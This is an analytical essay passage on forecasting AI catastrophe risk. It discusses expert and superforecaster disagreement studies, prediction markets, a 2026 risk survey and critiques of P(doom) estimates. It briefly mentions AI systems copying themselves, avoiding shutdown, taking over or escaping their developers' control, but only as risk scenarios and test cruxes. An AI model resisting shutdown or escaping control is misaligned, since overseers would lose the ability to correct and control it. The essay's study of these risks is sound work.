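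For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI, who were experts in the field, and 11 sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters. The participants looked for questions of this kind, called *cruxes*, whose answers would be known by 2030 and would most change their views on existential catastrophe by 2100. Over eight weeks in 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

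The discussions changed forecasts little. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Resolving one of the top cruxes would on average close only 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between the median pair of participants.

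The two groups agreed much more on a broader question. When the researchers asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including major falls in population and very low well-being, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The ratio between the groups fell from about 170 to 1.3. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about when the harm would come and how bad it would be. Combining the groups' estimates of existential catastrophe would hide this.

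Rosenberg and colleagues regret that they didn't ask how the cruxes were correlated. Suppose two findings would each double a forecaster's odds of catastrophe, starting from a probability of 5%. Either alone would raise the estimate to 9.5%. Both would raise it to 17.4% if they were independent evidence, but if the second nearly always followed the first, the estimate should stay close to 9.5%. Forecasters can avoid this problem by using a tree, in which they estimate the probability of the second finding given the first, and then the risk given both.

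### Linked markets

Prediction markets can give traders a reason to remove contradictions between prices. Suppose one contract pays a dollar if there is a catastrophic takeover, another if there is catastrophic misuse without a takeover, and a third if there is any AI catastrophe. If they cost 5, 3 and 7 cents, a trader can sell the first two for 8 cents and buy the third for 7. The third contract will cover whatever she owes on the first two, so she keeps at least a cent. Trades like this push the first two prices down and the third up, which reduces the contradiction.

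Markets can also price conditional probabilities. If a contract on a great-power race costs 30 cents and one on a race followed by a catastrophe costs 20, the market's probability of a catastrophe given a race is 20/30, or 67%. A market can also offer a bet on that conditional probability directly and refund it if no race happens. The economist Robin Hanson has designed *combinatorial markets*, in which a program keeps many such prices consistent by adjusting the related ones after every trade.

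A contract on extinction will be worth too little even to someone who expects to win, because nobody can collect winnings afterward. Traders also have little reason to tie up money for decades to earn a cent. Linked markets are probably more useful for the early branches of a tree, such as the results of safety tests by 2030, than for the final outcome.

### A survey of major risks in 2026

Many of these ideas appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey held between 19 May and 10 June. It asked AI experts, superforecasters and the public about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Some questions assumed slow progress by 2030, with AI remaining a capable assistant, and others assumed rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts'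 medians for a catastrophe caused by AI were:

| Progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The survey also asked about catastrophe from any cause. The experts' median estimate of its probability by 2100 was 15% if progress was rapid. The institute divided each respondent's AI estimate by that person's total, which avoids comparing medians from different people. The median expert attributed about 67% of the risk to AI if progress was rapid and roughly 30% if it was slow.

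Those answers roughly fit together. If 2% is about 30% of the total in the slow case, the total is about 6.7%, leaving 4.7% for other causes. In the rapid case, other causes account for about 5%. The experts therefore seem to expect rapid progress to raise the risk of an AI catastrophe without much changing the risk from other causes. But some respondents argued that AI is becoming so involved in every danger that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. For them, the split between AI and other causes depends on the rules for attributing a catastrophe to one or the other.

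An overall estimate requires a probability for each scenario. If progress could only be slow or rapid, the risk by 2100 would be 2% plus 8 points times the chance of rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), which describes the same panel, gives a figure of 23% for rapid progress, but this is the average expert's prediction of the share of panelists who will say in 2030 that progress has been rapid. Someone could expect 23% of the panel to say so without giving rapid progress a 23% chance, so the figure can't be used as that chance to get an overall risk of 3.8%. The institute corrected its wording after readers pointed out the difference.

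The survey also covered smaller harms, including an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median probability of such an event by 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that the event, if it happens, will come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it will come by 2035. If "happens" means "happens by 2050", the experts' figures imply overall probabilities of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

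The Delphi experts gave 21.5% to catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030. That is higher than the other panel's 16% for any AI-driven event, even though the Delphi threshold for deaths was a million instead of 50 and the financial threshold was the same. Although the Delphi study also counted intangible harms and the two panels had different members, it is hard to see how both figures could be right. The five-level scale can't explain the difference, because its pull towards 20% would have slightly lowered the 21.5%.

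### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Better questions may not help if nobody has the knowledge to answer them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. She can count similar past events, as car insurers do. She can calculate it from a reliable theory, which is partly how scientists estimate the risk from asteroids. Or she can rely on her own judgement. They think AI extinction has no similar past events and no adequate theory, so forecasters can rely only on judgement.

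Those judgements vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts gave at least 12% for extinction from AI by 2100, while a quarter of superforecasters gave figures close to zero, even though participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't use such numbers to justify burdensome restrictions, for instance on publishing AI models, because governments couldn't explain the numbers to the people affected. Pooling forecasts doesn't help if most forecasters share the same biases, and they might, because people who worry about AI may be more likely to become AI safety researchers or to take up forecasting.

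They also argue that we can't tell from track records who is right about rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. By their calculation, it would take around a trillion forecasts to show with the Brier score that the first is better. But this assumes that the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, about 80,000 would be enough, because their scores would differ only on the 800 or so events with true probabilities below 1%. Testing forecasters on rare events is therefore difficult but not hopeless. The harder problem is that skill with other rare events may not carry over to AI.

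Narayanan and Kapoor object to these estimates because they lack evidence, not because they reject probabilities for unique events in principle. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies should also help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, which is a reasonable way to decide who must justify a law but provides no evidence that the risk is low.

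Another reader pointed out that an estimate may already include the effect of prevention. If the risk from an asteroid is low because people would deflect it, the low figure is no reason to stop preparing. Researchers can address this by asking for the risk with and without a particular policy, as the Delphi study did with its two scenarios. The answers would still be judgements, but they would concern the decision a government has to make.

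Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) offer a broader defence in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, arguing that governments can't set priorities or weigh one risk against another without some quantities. They reviewed 67 published estimates and found no single best method, but recommend wider use of the Delphi technique and other structured ways of questioning experts. Critics can also find a strong example in the review. Two analyses of the risk of a pandemic from research on dangerous flu viruses used the same simple model but got probabilities more than seven orders of magnitude apart. Breaking a problem into steps shows where people disagree, but it may not reduce the disagreement.

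The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that exchanging P(doom) estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation. He writes that people make forecasts for many reasons besides accuracy, including small talk, attention and reputation. He sees some promise in a project that asks AI forecasters about losses of different sizes, from a thousand lives or a billion pounds to a tenth of the world's population. Forecasts of smaller losses can be checked, and might help in judging the larger ones. The AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5%.

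The smaller losses will help predict the larger ones only if both come from the same kinds of failure. Scientists can extrapolate from small asteroids to large ones because the same physics applies to both. A record of fraud and industrial accidents involving AI might be of very little use for estimating the risk of a takeover. A chain of questions could make the connection explicit: how likely is an AI failure to kill a thousand people, how likely is one that large to kill a million, and so on. The first steps would eventually have a track record, and readers could see how much of the final estimate depends on the steps without one.

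Harford also complains that even an accurate forecast can be useless. He recalls that planners at a mainframe computer maker carefully predicted the world's demand for computing power but didn't consider whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. A single probability of doom has the same weakness. A 10% risk calls for better vaccines and tighter control of laboratories if it comes mostly from terrorists with engineered pathogens, but for entirely different measures if it comes mostly from systems escaping their developers' control.
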